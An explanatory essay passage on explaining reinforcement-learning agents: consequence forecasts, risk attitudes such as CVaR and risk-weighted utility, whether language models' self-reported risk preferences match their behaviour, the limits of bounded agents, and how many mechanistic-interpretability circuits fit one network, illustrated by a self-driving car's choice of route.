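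The quantity can also be an event, such as running out of fuel. Oₕ is then the probability that it happens at step h. An explanation has to stop after some number of steps, H. If every reward is between −1 and 1, the discounted rewards it omits add up to at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in size. With γ = 0.9 and 30 steps, this limit is about 0.42, and the explainer can disclose it.

The method learns these figures by estimating the total over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracting each total from the one after it. It can learn from data in which the agent tried other actions, so it also makes forecasts for actions the policy would not choose.

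Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that earns rewards for picking up and delivering a passenger, and loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel. Each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, which wastes fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi going straight to the passenger, with delivery most likely after 9 or 10 steps. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger only after about 18 steps. In another situation, the taxi chose to go south even though the forecast gave it about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, because going east carried a comparable risk and would have taken longer. A passenger would want to know about this risk, which the value function would not have shown.

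The forecasts were accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.001 against exact calculations for every event, and Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable and trustworthy. But the forecast probability of running out of fuel was off by as much as 0.17 for actions that the policy chose and 0.34 for those it didn't. An explanation that understated the risk of a rejected action by that much could wrongly make that action look safer than the chosen one.

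### Why this and not that

Several methods are designed to answer questions of the form "Why B rather than A?" *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes one that simulates both options. The user might ask why a robot in a grid goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The program raises the value of the actions the user suggested, which yields a second policy that follows the suggestion near the current position. It then simulates both policies, translates the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that only the robot's own policy would have.

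If the environment is random, their method can use the single most probable path for each policy. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this may leave out much of what could happen. In the example of the two routes, the most probable trip on B takes 20 minutes, so the explanation would be that B takes 20 minutes and A takes 30. This is the same half-truth that could make a passenger miss a flight, although here no one intended to mislead.

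The choice of alternative also matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compares the agent's choice with its second-best action. Its program, COViz, makes a simulated car on a highway take that action, lets the policy drive for another seven steps, and shows both futures side by side. Using the second-best action by default is a useful safeguard, because an operator free to pick the comparison could justify route B by pointing to a third route that always takes an hour.

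Language models can make these tools easier to use. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer questions about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One copy selects an explanation tool, another describes the result in words, and three more write and check code when needed. A user can ask what would happen if the agent behaved more conservatively, or if a simple on-off controller replaced it. The system simulates the alternative and compares the two outcomes. In one case, it explained that reversing the agent's behaviour would fix a temporary problem in one tank but make a similar problem worse in another.

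The system chose the right tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. This measures how well it interprets questions, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether users understood the agent better afterwards. The language model also adds another possible source of error, because it could misdescribe an accurate forecast.

### Do people understand the agent better?

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies in which people had to work out what a simulated driver valued by ranking its preferences for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right. Some saw simulations of the two futures, some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action, and some saw both. In both studies, people who saw both did significantly better than those who saw only one. The bars show the agent's goals and the simulations show what it will do, and apparently people can't easily infer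 one from the other.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people predict an agent's next move. They trained additional models alongside the agent that each learned how strongly one source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, affects each state. To explain a choice, their program compares these influences along the agent's path with those along the path the user expected.

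In the study, 81 people watched an agent cross a grid to a green square, avoiding dangerous objects that the participants could not identify in advance. They had to predict whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers rigged the first round so everyone guessed wrong and then measured the next two.

| Explanation shown | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Influences along the two paths | 18 of 21 people (86%) |
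| Average value of each path | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The new explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but with such small groups their advantage over the other two kinds was not statistically significant. The explanations were also not entirely faithful. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues used the additional models to predict the agent's actions, the predictions were correct 72% to 76% of the time, and more than 90% of the time where the influences were strongest. The wording also implies more than the models support. One explanation includes the words "going down feels safer", but nothing in the program corresponds to a feeling.

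### Whose forecast is it?

A forecast from a separate simulator might describe the simulator rather than the agent. In the earlier example, the car wrongly puts the chance of a jam at 2% instead of 10%. Its own estimate for B is then 0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × 90 = 21.4 minutes, while an accurate traffic simulator gives 27. The simulator's figure is better for planning the passenger's day, but the car based its decision on 21.4, so an explanation that gives only 27 is not faithful. It also hides the car's error, which would keep it choosing B long after it should have switched.

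An explainer who has both figures should give both and say which is which. The agent's own figure is harder to get. Belief maps record it during training. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) instead modify the agent's own value estimator to predict each of the next several rewards separately. The forecast then comes from that estimator rather than from a model added later.

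Either kind of forecast can be wrong. Simulators that learn from data are especially prone to error over long periods, because each step builds on any errors in the previous one. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets 50 steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

One bad outcome doesn't show that a forecast was wrong, since a 10% risk of a 90-minute trip means that some trips will take that long. Errors become easier to see over many trips. If an operator claims that B jams 2% of the time and the true figure is 10%, 30 trips will include three jams on average, rather than the 0.6 that the claim implies.

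### Policies that never look ahead

Some agents have no expectations to report. A network that learned to copy human drivers may brake whenever a person is in front of it, without estimating what would happen otherwise. Some reinforcement learning methods search directly for a good policy, and the resulting network can choose an action in each state without estimating future rewards. A simulator can still predict the consequences of such an agent's actions, but the agent did not use those predictions to choose what to do.

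If braking led to higher rewards during training, the car became more likely to brake, and the avoided collisions explain why it has this policy. This explanation doesn't show that the car predicted a collision on this occasion, and it doesn't apply to a car that only copied people.

Krajna and colleagues' proactive explanation for the stopping car ends with the claim that the car didn't want to injure the pedestrian. If the car makes no forecast, no one has grounds to believe this. An honest explanation would be that the car brakes when it detects a person ahead, and that according to a simulation it would otherwise have hit the pedestrian.

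A tester can sometimes find out which description is right by changing the consequences but keeping the person in view. If a solid barrier separates her from the road, a car that relies on predicted collisions should keep going, while one that reacts to the sight of a person will brake anyway. This test is informative only if the car's training included barriers. Such methods are still uncommon. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and notes that few look for changes to a situation that would change the agent's action.

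### How many consequences are too many?

The taxi forecasts cover six kinds of event, so forecasting 30 steps produces 180 probabilities for each action, too many for a person to use while deciding whether to get into a taxi.

A contrastive explanation, which compares the action with one alternative, is much shorter than a full one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents whose goals and plans a programmer writes by hand. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee. The full explanation has six parts, but only two of them explain why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card. In 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length as the full explanations grew longer.

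Winikoff then showed 104 people the decisions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, against 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who were given no explanation. But when asked directly, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one gave the reason the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

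Higher trust doesn't mean better understanding. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) found little advantage in contrastive explanations. It compared complete descriptions of an agent's policy with descriptions of how that policy differed from one people already knew. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. Contrastive explanations take extra effort because the reader must keep referring back to the other policy. This is probably less of a problem with a single decision between two roads.

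Krajna and colleagues suggest that people without perfect information want to know the worst, best and likely consequences. For route B, these fit into one sentence. But whoever shortens the list decides what to omit, and an operator could drop the 90-minute trip as unlikely. A standard format, fixed before the forecast is known, would take that decision away from the operator. The format would have to specify how unlikely an outcome must be to be left out, because the worst possible outcome of any car journey is a fatal crash.

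## Whose attitude to risk should an explanation report?

A passenger with a flight to catch can accept every figure in the forecast and still want route A. If the car tells her that B is faster on average, the statement is true but leaves out the one trip in ten on B that takes 90 minutes. It misleads her if she concludes that B is better for her, since that depends on how much a rare long delay matters to her.

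This is why Krajna and colleagues want explanations to take account of risk attitudes. People may avoid risk, seek it, or be neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Krajna and colleagues note that most research assumes neutrality because it is the easiest attitude to compute with.

### How cautious must someone be to prefer route A?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), one measure of caution, is the average outcome over a stated worst share of cases. A smaller share means more caution. As Gagne and Dayan (2021) explain in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, CVaR equals the ordinary average when the share is 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as the share shrinks to zero.

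On route B, the worst 10% of trips are the jammed ones. The worst 20% consist of those and an equal number of clear trips, so they average 55 minutes. For any share α of at least 10%, the average is

(0.1 × 90 + (α − 0.1) × 20) / α = 20 + 7/α minutes.

| Worst share considered | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 min | 27 min | B |
| 70% | 30 min | 30 min | Neither |
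| 50% | 30 min | 34 min | A |
| 20% | 30 min | 55 min | A |
| 10% | 30 min | 90 min | A |

The two routes are equal when 20 + 7/α = 30, which gives α = 0.7. Someone who looks only at the worst 70% of trips is indifferent, and anyone more cautious prefers A. Preferring A doesn't take much caution, since ignoring the luckiest third of trips is enough.

The formula matters when there are only a few possible outcomes. The usual definition averages every outcome worse than a cut-off. For B at 70%, those are only the jammed trips, so the average is 90 minutes. A common variant also includes outcomes equal to the cut-off, which here means every trip, and gives 27. The right answer, 30, requires counting only some of the clear trips, and a footnote in Gagne and Dayan gives a definition that does this. An operator that doesn't say which formula it used could pick the most convenient figure.

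We can use the same arithmetic to test the car's claims about itself. If the chance of a jam is p, a car that considers the worst share α of outcomes should switch to A once p is above α/7. A car that uses the ordinary average switches at about 14%, one that considers the worst half at about 7%, and one that considers the worst tenth at 1.4%. If we see the car take B once when the chance of a jam is 10%, we learn only that its α is at least 70%.

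An observer who overlooks risk may misread such behaviour. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a game with uncertain rewards, and a model with CVaR fitted 40% of them better than one without it. Many of these people were strongly risk-averse, but the model without CVaR had made them look like slow learners or people who repeat their last choice out of habit.

### Keeping the whole range of outcomes

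An agent that stores only the average can't report any of these figures. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) describes a method in which the agent learns the probability of each possible return. After each step, the agent takes the returns it predicts from the new state, discounts them, and adds the reward it has just received. It then moves its earlier prediction toward the result. For route B, it might store ten equally likely returns, nine of −20 and one of −90. A list this short could still miss a rarer event, such as a road closure on one trip in 200.

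Théate and Ernst point out that distributional agents, though they store the range of outcomes, usually still choose by the average, and that developers adopt the method mainly because it improves average performance. A car that works this way could truthfully display the 90-minute trip on its screen even though the length of that trip affected its choice only through the average.

Théate and Ernst propose scoring each action by a weighted sum of its average return and its return in the worst cases. Suppose the car gives 95% of the weight to the average and 5% to the worst tenth of trips. Route B then scores −(0.95 × 27 + 0.05 × 90) = −30.15, and the car takes A. An explanation of that choice would have to include the weights.

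Even "it considers the worst 10%" may not be specific enough when an agent makes several decisions in a row. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent has a 90% chance of receiving 2 and a 10% chance of facing another choice. There it can take 0 for certain, or accept a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. At the start, planning to gamble gives an average of 0.7 over the worst 10% of cases, which is better than 0. But if the agent reaches the second choice and considers the worst 10% again, the gamble's result is a loss of 2, so it takes the 0 instead. An honest explanation of its original plan would therefore have turned out wrong.

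An agent can avoid this by continuing to measure risk from the start of the journey, but it then has to remember how the journey has gone so far. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give the agent a running record of its past rewards for this purpose. A car with such a record might choose differently at the same junction depending on whether it had already lost 40 minutes, and an explanation that covered only the road ahead would omit the reason for the difference.

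### One trip or a thousand

Krajna and colleagues object to the usual defence of the average, that it works out best over many trials, because people often get only one. A passenger who takes route B once has a 10% chance of a slower trip than on A. Over ten trips, the chance that B takes longer in total is higher, at 26%, because two jams are enough to cancel the savings. That chance falls to 7% over 100 trips and to about 0.001% over 1,000. So the average is a good guide for an operator with a large fleet, but not necessarily for a passenger making one trip to the airport.

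*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) shows how much this difference can matter. In one example, an automated rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such cases at once, refusing the gamble looks unreasonably cautious, because always taking it saves 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

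Thoma concludes that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine acts for. It may need to be risk-averse if it acts for an individual user, but it should be risk-neutral if it acts for a designer or regulator who controls many decisions. Developers usually train agents to maximise an average, and so implicitly adopt the second view.

This argument depends on the cases being independent, as Thoma specifies. A thousand cars that take route B on the same morning all meet the same jam, so the operator can't average out the delay across them and has to average over many days instead.

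Even one car trip can involve three attitudes to risk. The car chose B because it considers only the average. The passenger has a flight to catch and may care mostly about the worst case. The operator runs thousands of trips and wants the lowest total. "B is the best route" could therefore be true for the operator but false for the passenger, and she can't tell from the sentence whose standard it uses.

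### Whose attitude should decide?

Philosophers disagree about which attitude to risk should govern a choice made for someone else. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example with the same structure as the two routes. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the average loss is 1.8 years. Thoma thinks a patient could reasonably choose either.

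Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory is one way to represent both choices as rational. When an option has two possible outcomes, its value is

worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's risk attitude. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which treats a 90% chance of the better outcome as if it were 81%. The risky treatment is then worth −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 years, so this person accepts the certain loss of two. The same person values route B at −90 + 0.81 × 70 = −33.3 and takes A.

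There are three main positions on which attitude to risk a doctor should use when choosing for a patient. On the deferential view, the doctor should follow the patient's attitude. On the permissive view, the doctor may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, there is one correct attitude, whatever the doctor or patient prefers.

Buchak argues for deferring to the patient's attitude to risk when it is known. When it isn't, she would use the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes, because nobody could reasonably complain that a choice within those limits was too safe. Thoma replies that Buchak doesn't explain why being too cautious should be easier to excuse than being too bold. More recently, Buchak (2026) has argued that taking a risk for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. Luc Bovens, by contrast, thinks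 it reasonable to be more cautious for others than for oneself, since whoever chooses is responsible for the outcome.

Much of this depends on whether people value safety for itself or only as a way of getting other things. Suppose the doctor chooses the risky treatment for a cautious patient, who loses no years of life. If she was cautious only in order to live longer, she got everything she wanted. If she also cared about not being exposed to the risk, the doctor deprived her of something despite the good result. Thoma finds the case for deference strong if people value safety for itself, and doubtful if they value it only as a means.

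In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) apply the dispute to AI systems that act with little supervision. If the system represents its user, for example by arranging meetings in the user's name, they think it should copy the user's attitude to risk. If it is a tool for getting results, developers can set the attitude, provided that users can choose between products and see how each performs. They model this on a broker's table of investment portfolios, in which the conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year and at worst lost 14%, while the aggressive one returned 10% and at worst lost 44.4%.

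Reporting only the average return would suit investors who are neutral about risk, but most of these investors probably aren't. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 13% to 29% were neutral.

Whichever attitude to risk a system should use, a faithful explanation gives the one that actually produced the decision. If the car used the average when it should have deferred to the passenger, she needs to know this to object. An operator that says the car "chose the best route for you" is claiming that the car did defer to her, and it has no grounds for that claim if it never asked about her flight.

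### Do language models know their own attitude to risk?

The operator can look up which rule the car uses. Most language models have no such setting, so the obvious approach is to ask them. Betley and others tried this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), training models to make risky choices without training them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a model called itself "risk-seeking" when asked how it tends to choose between lotteries.

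Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran further experiments of this kind in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to make choices such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer matched the model's training, even when the training had made only a very simple change to one layer of the network.

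The answers were correct, but it is less clear how the model reached them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* attributes such results to the model's privileged access to its own internals. But Bozoukov and colleagues produced the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to the network's internal activity, and suggest that the model may be adopting a persona that depends on the context. If training pushes a model towards risky-sounding answers in general, its self-description will match its choices even if it has not examined how it chooses.

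In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (October 2026) showed that a model's self-reported attitude to risk can also differ from its behaviour. They added various patterns to the internal activity of four small open-weight models. They measured self-report with two psychological questionnaires and behaviour with two gambling games, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and decides when to stop.

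Patterns based on descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed behaviour in 0 of 40. Patterns based on the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. The researchers then combined opposing patterns, one of each kind. In 69% to 89% of combinations, this made a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse.

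Economists have long distinguished between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and Kocielnik's experiment is a good reason to keep it. Bozoukov's models produced accurate descriptions of themselves after one kind of training, but this doesn't show that a model altered in another way would too. If a model manages investments and its output describes it as cautious, someone should check that description against the investments it makes.

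A model may not have a single attitude to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that some models were consistent across simulated tasks that included navigation, medical triage and investment. But when Kocielnik and colleagues took patterns from a model's choices in one of two games and applied them to the other, only 7% of the effect on behaviour remained. According to *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people treat gains and losses, describes Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles. It is therefore safer for an explanation to describe the model's attitude in one kind of decision than to call the model "risk-averse" in general.

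Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the attitude an explicit setting. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to accept a target level of risk each time someone uses it, including levels not used in training. The operator can then log and disclose the requested level, and tests like the one with the jams can show whether the model's behavior matched it.

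### Fitting the explanation to the person

An explainer that knows how someone feels about risk can use this to influence them. Krajna and colleagues warn that plausible explanations can obtain "misinformed consent" to harmful decisions, and selecting facts to suit a person's attitude is an effective way to obtain it. Suppose an operator earns more when its cars take route B. It tells a relaxed passenger that B saves three minutes on average, and a nervous one that B is faster nine times out of ten. Both statements are true, so the passengers won't find a contradiction if they compare them, but the operator has told neither of them about the 90-minute trip.

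The opposite case is harder to judge. If the operator charges extra for route A, it might mention the 90-minute trip only to nervous passengers. They would most want to know about it, and hiding it from them would be worse. But the operator tells them because they are likely to pay, and it would stop telling them if it earned more from B.

A well-meaning explainer can also misjudge a person's attitude to risk. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked them to predict those people's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than people showed. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. An assistant that relied on such predictions would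 tend to overemphasise dangers, and more for some groups than for others.

Giving everyone only the average favours people who are neutral about risk. A better option is to give everyone the same figures and say how the answer depends on their attitude to risk, which Krajna and colleagues call a sensitivity analysis. For the car, the explanation could be: "B averages 27 minutes and A takes 30, but one trip in ten on B takes 90. This car chooses the route with the lower average. If avoiding a long delay matters more to you than saving three minutes, A is better." The operator can say this without knowing anything about the passenger.

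It could also let her set the car's attitude to risk herself before the trip. If she chooses "avoid long delays" and the car takes A, her choice is part of the real reason, and the explanation can include it. Many passengers will never change the default setting, so the explanation should specify whether the passenger or the operator chose the setting.

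## What must an explanation admit about the limits of the agent?

Suppose there is also a route C, which always takes 24 minutes, but the car's search never examined it. C never jams and is three minutes faster than B on average. It is also six minutes faster than A every time, so even a passenger who insisted on A for safety would have been better off taking C.

"B is the best route" is then false, though the operator may sincerely believe it. "B had the lowest average of the routes the car examined" is true, and it is faithful because the car did choose by comparing those averages. A passenger who hears it also knows that a better route might exist. The third requirement in the 2022 proposal is that explanations disclose such limits.

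### Ideal and limited reasoners

Krajna and colleagues distinguish between explaining an ideal solver, which they call the ontological perspective, and explaining a real agent, which they call the epistemological perspective. The ideal solver has a full model of the problem and enough computing power to solve it exactly. A real agent lacks some of the information or computing power, so it approximates.

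An explanation of an ideal solver's choice only needs to describe the problem, because every exact method finds an equally good answer. A real agent's choice also depends on how it searched. Two cars with the same map and the same goal can take different roads because one searched for longer.

The car might have missed route C because its map was older than the road, because it had only two seconds to search, or because its search discards any route that starts by heading away from the destination, as C does. The remedy is a new map, more time or a different search method, depending on the cause, so anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which limit applied.

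### Six examples without a limited agent

Krajna and colleagues' shortest-path problem comes in six versions, which differ in whether chance affects travel times, whether other agents can interfere, and whether the policy is deterministic or random. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a random one chooses among actions with set probabilities.

| Travel times | Agents | Policy | What the explanation must admit about limits |
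|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One | Deterministic | Nothing, because the algorithm has all the information and can use it efficiently |
| Random | One | Deterministic | If the agent sees only part of the situation, that a deterministic policy may perform worse |
| Random | One | Random | Nothing, because the agent can calculate an optimal solution |
| Fixed | Several | Deterministic | The effect of allowing only deterministic policies |
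| Fixed | Several | Random | Nothing about the algorithm, and the restriction to deterministic policies no longer applies |
| Random | Several | Random | Uncertainty about the environment and the other agents, but nothing about the algorithm |

The six examples omit two of the eight possible combinations, but a more serious gap is that they all assume an agent that can optimise exactly, whatever resources this takes. The only limits in them come from outside the agent, such as incomplete observations or a rule that its policy must be deterministic. None of the examples could produce the mistake with route C, because an exact algorithm with C on its map would find that route. Krajna and colleagues say that explanations should present a decision as made to the best of the agent's knowledge, but they never demonstrate this third requirement and leave the details to future research.

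A demonstration would need a record of which routes the car examined, which it discarded and why. It could also include a limit on how much time a route the car missed might have saved. If the destination is 18 kilometres away in a straight line and no road in the area allows more than 60 kilometres an hour, no legal route can take less than 18 minutes. Without knowing anything about C, the operator can say that B averages 27 minutes and that an unexamined route could save at most nine minutes. Optimisation software already reports a similar figure, called the optimality gap.

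### What goes wrong when limits stay hidden

Krajna and colleagues expect explanations that omit the agent's limits to cause three kinds of harm. One is missed opportunities. For example, a passenger who hears that B is the best route has no reason to look at a map, and so may miss route C.

An explanation must also admit that the agent may not foresee every risk. Suppose the car has records of only 20 trips on B, none of which met a jam. If the true chance of a jam is 10%, 20 trips in a row would be clear about 12% of the time. "B takes 20 minutes" would then unintentionally leave out the possibility of a 90-minute trip. "B took 20 minutes on all 20 recorded trips" is more honest, and a statistician could add that 20 clear trips are compatible with a jam rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence), which is also the rate at which A becomes faster on average.

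The last is bad intent passed off as ignorance. Suppose the operator deletes C from the map because it bypasses a client's shops. "The car did not examine C" is then true, and it sounds like an ordinary technical limit. Unless the explainer also has to say where the limits came from, admitting them can be another way to exploit the recipient's disadvantage that the unfairness theorem describes. An auditor could check whether the missing routes are mostly ones that would cost the operator money, and whether equally obscure roads past the shops are still on the map.

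### Can an explanation be both accurate and comprehensible?

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that an explainer who wants to tell the truth cannot always do so, because for some decisions of advanced AI systems, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.

His example is a neural network that decides mortgage applications using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100, together with the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is accurate but useless. An explanation that names only the two most influential facts is easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

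Yampolskiy supports the claim with two mathematical arguments. The first treats explanation as compression, since an explanation should be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information.

The second argument treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given consistent formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation.

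Yampolskiy has since helped to criticise these arguments in a survey with Brcic, which lists the claim as unproven. The survey points out that the argument equates explanation with proof, doesn't specify what accuracy is relative to, and doesn't cover truthful explanations by a system with incomplete information, which is the case that matters for route C.

The proof argument fits the ideal solver much better than the limited one. Suppose the chess program searched a million positions and sacrificed its queen because the resulting positions got the highest ratings. Those ratings explain the move, whether or not anyone can prove the sacrifice wins. The compression argument is also weaker than it looks. It shows that some strings are incompressible, but a trained credit model is not an arbitrary string, and explaining one refusal doesn't require reconstructing the whole model.

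An explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate, although the mortgage example treats the two as the same. Suppose a simpler model approves anyone whose points add up to zero or more. An applicant's income contributes −60, her missed payments −25, and the other 98 facts +30, for a total of −55. If those 98 facts could never contribute more than +70, the bank can tell her that with her income and missed payments, nothing else could have got her the loan, which is a short, comprehensible and completely accurate explanation.

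Some decisions won't have an explanation like this, because they result from thousands of small interactions. An honest explainer can tell the applicant so, and she will understand, but she will learn very little about what to change. Yampolskiy is probably right that some systems will be too complicated for anyone to follow in full, but it may still be possible to say something true and useful about their decisions.

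### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Many explanation methods build a simpler model that imitates the original. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that if the imitation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. She concludes that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, and that people can't be sure which ones.

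The errors can be frequent. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests of feature attribution methods in which even the best only approached 85% agreement with the original model. Even an imitation that makes the same decisions may make them for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a way that ProPublica's model couldn't represent, which could have made race look important when it wasn't.

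This is a good objection to using a simple model as a stand-in for a complicated one, but it doesn't apply to every short explanation. "The car takes the route with the lowest average of those it examined" can be exactly true even though it omits how the car's network estimates travel times. It describes one part of the process, and a tester can check it by changing the averages.

### Is there only one mechanism to find?

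Another option is to look inside the network and describe what it computes, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a set of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. If every task had exactly one circuit, that circuit would be a strong candidate for the true explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many explanations fit the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in 535.8 ways on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations of one network,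 most of them incompatible with each other. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, but larger networks had more.

Language models raise the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both were 100% accurate.

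Chen and colleagues infer that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model, although they measured each circuit's accuracy with all other connections switched off. The results show that each circuit can do the task on its own, but they are weaker evidence that the complete model normally uses both.

Changing a network's activity while it runs is a more direct test, but the results are easy to overinterpret. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions. In one, the model has to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity from when the model answered only the first step. The models then usually gave the first step's answer, such as "Simba", while changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

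These 12 neurons may not be the only explanation of the answer, because smaller groups can also change it. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and in one model, four neurons were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba". The full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two smaller groups with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone.

A separate experiment, on capital cities, shows how a standard test can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. A researcher who ran only the first test could have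 wrongly concluded that they store the answer.

Two competent analysts could reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed a small version of GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, using thousands of combinations of settings from published research. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common kind of statement attributed the behaviour to early layers of the network, and the next most common to late layers.

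Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, so the analyses did find something real. The study covers one small, old model and one task, and larger models could behave differently.

Different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models by varying how common the words in a copying task were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with common words also helped with rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

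Mahale tested whether the analysts were describing one mechanism in different ways and found almost no correlation between how the circuits behaved, which suggests they were not. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the method of discovery fixed, while Mahale also changed the method. Disagreement between methods therefore seems to be the bigger problem for anyone who wants to use circuits as evidence.

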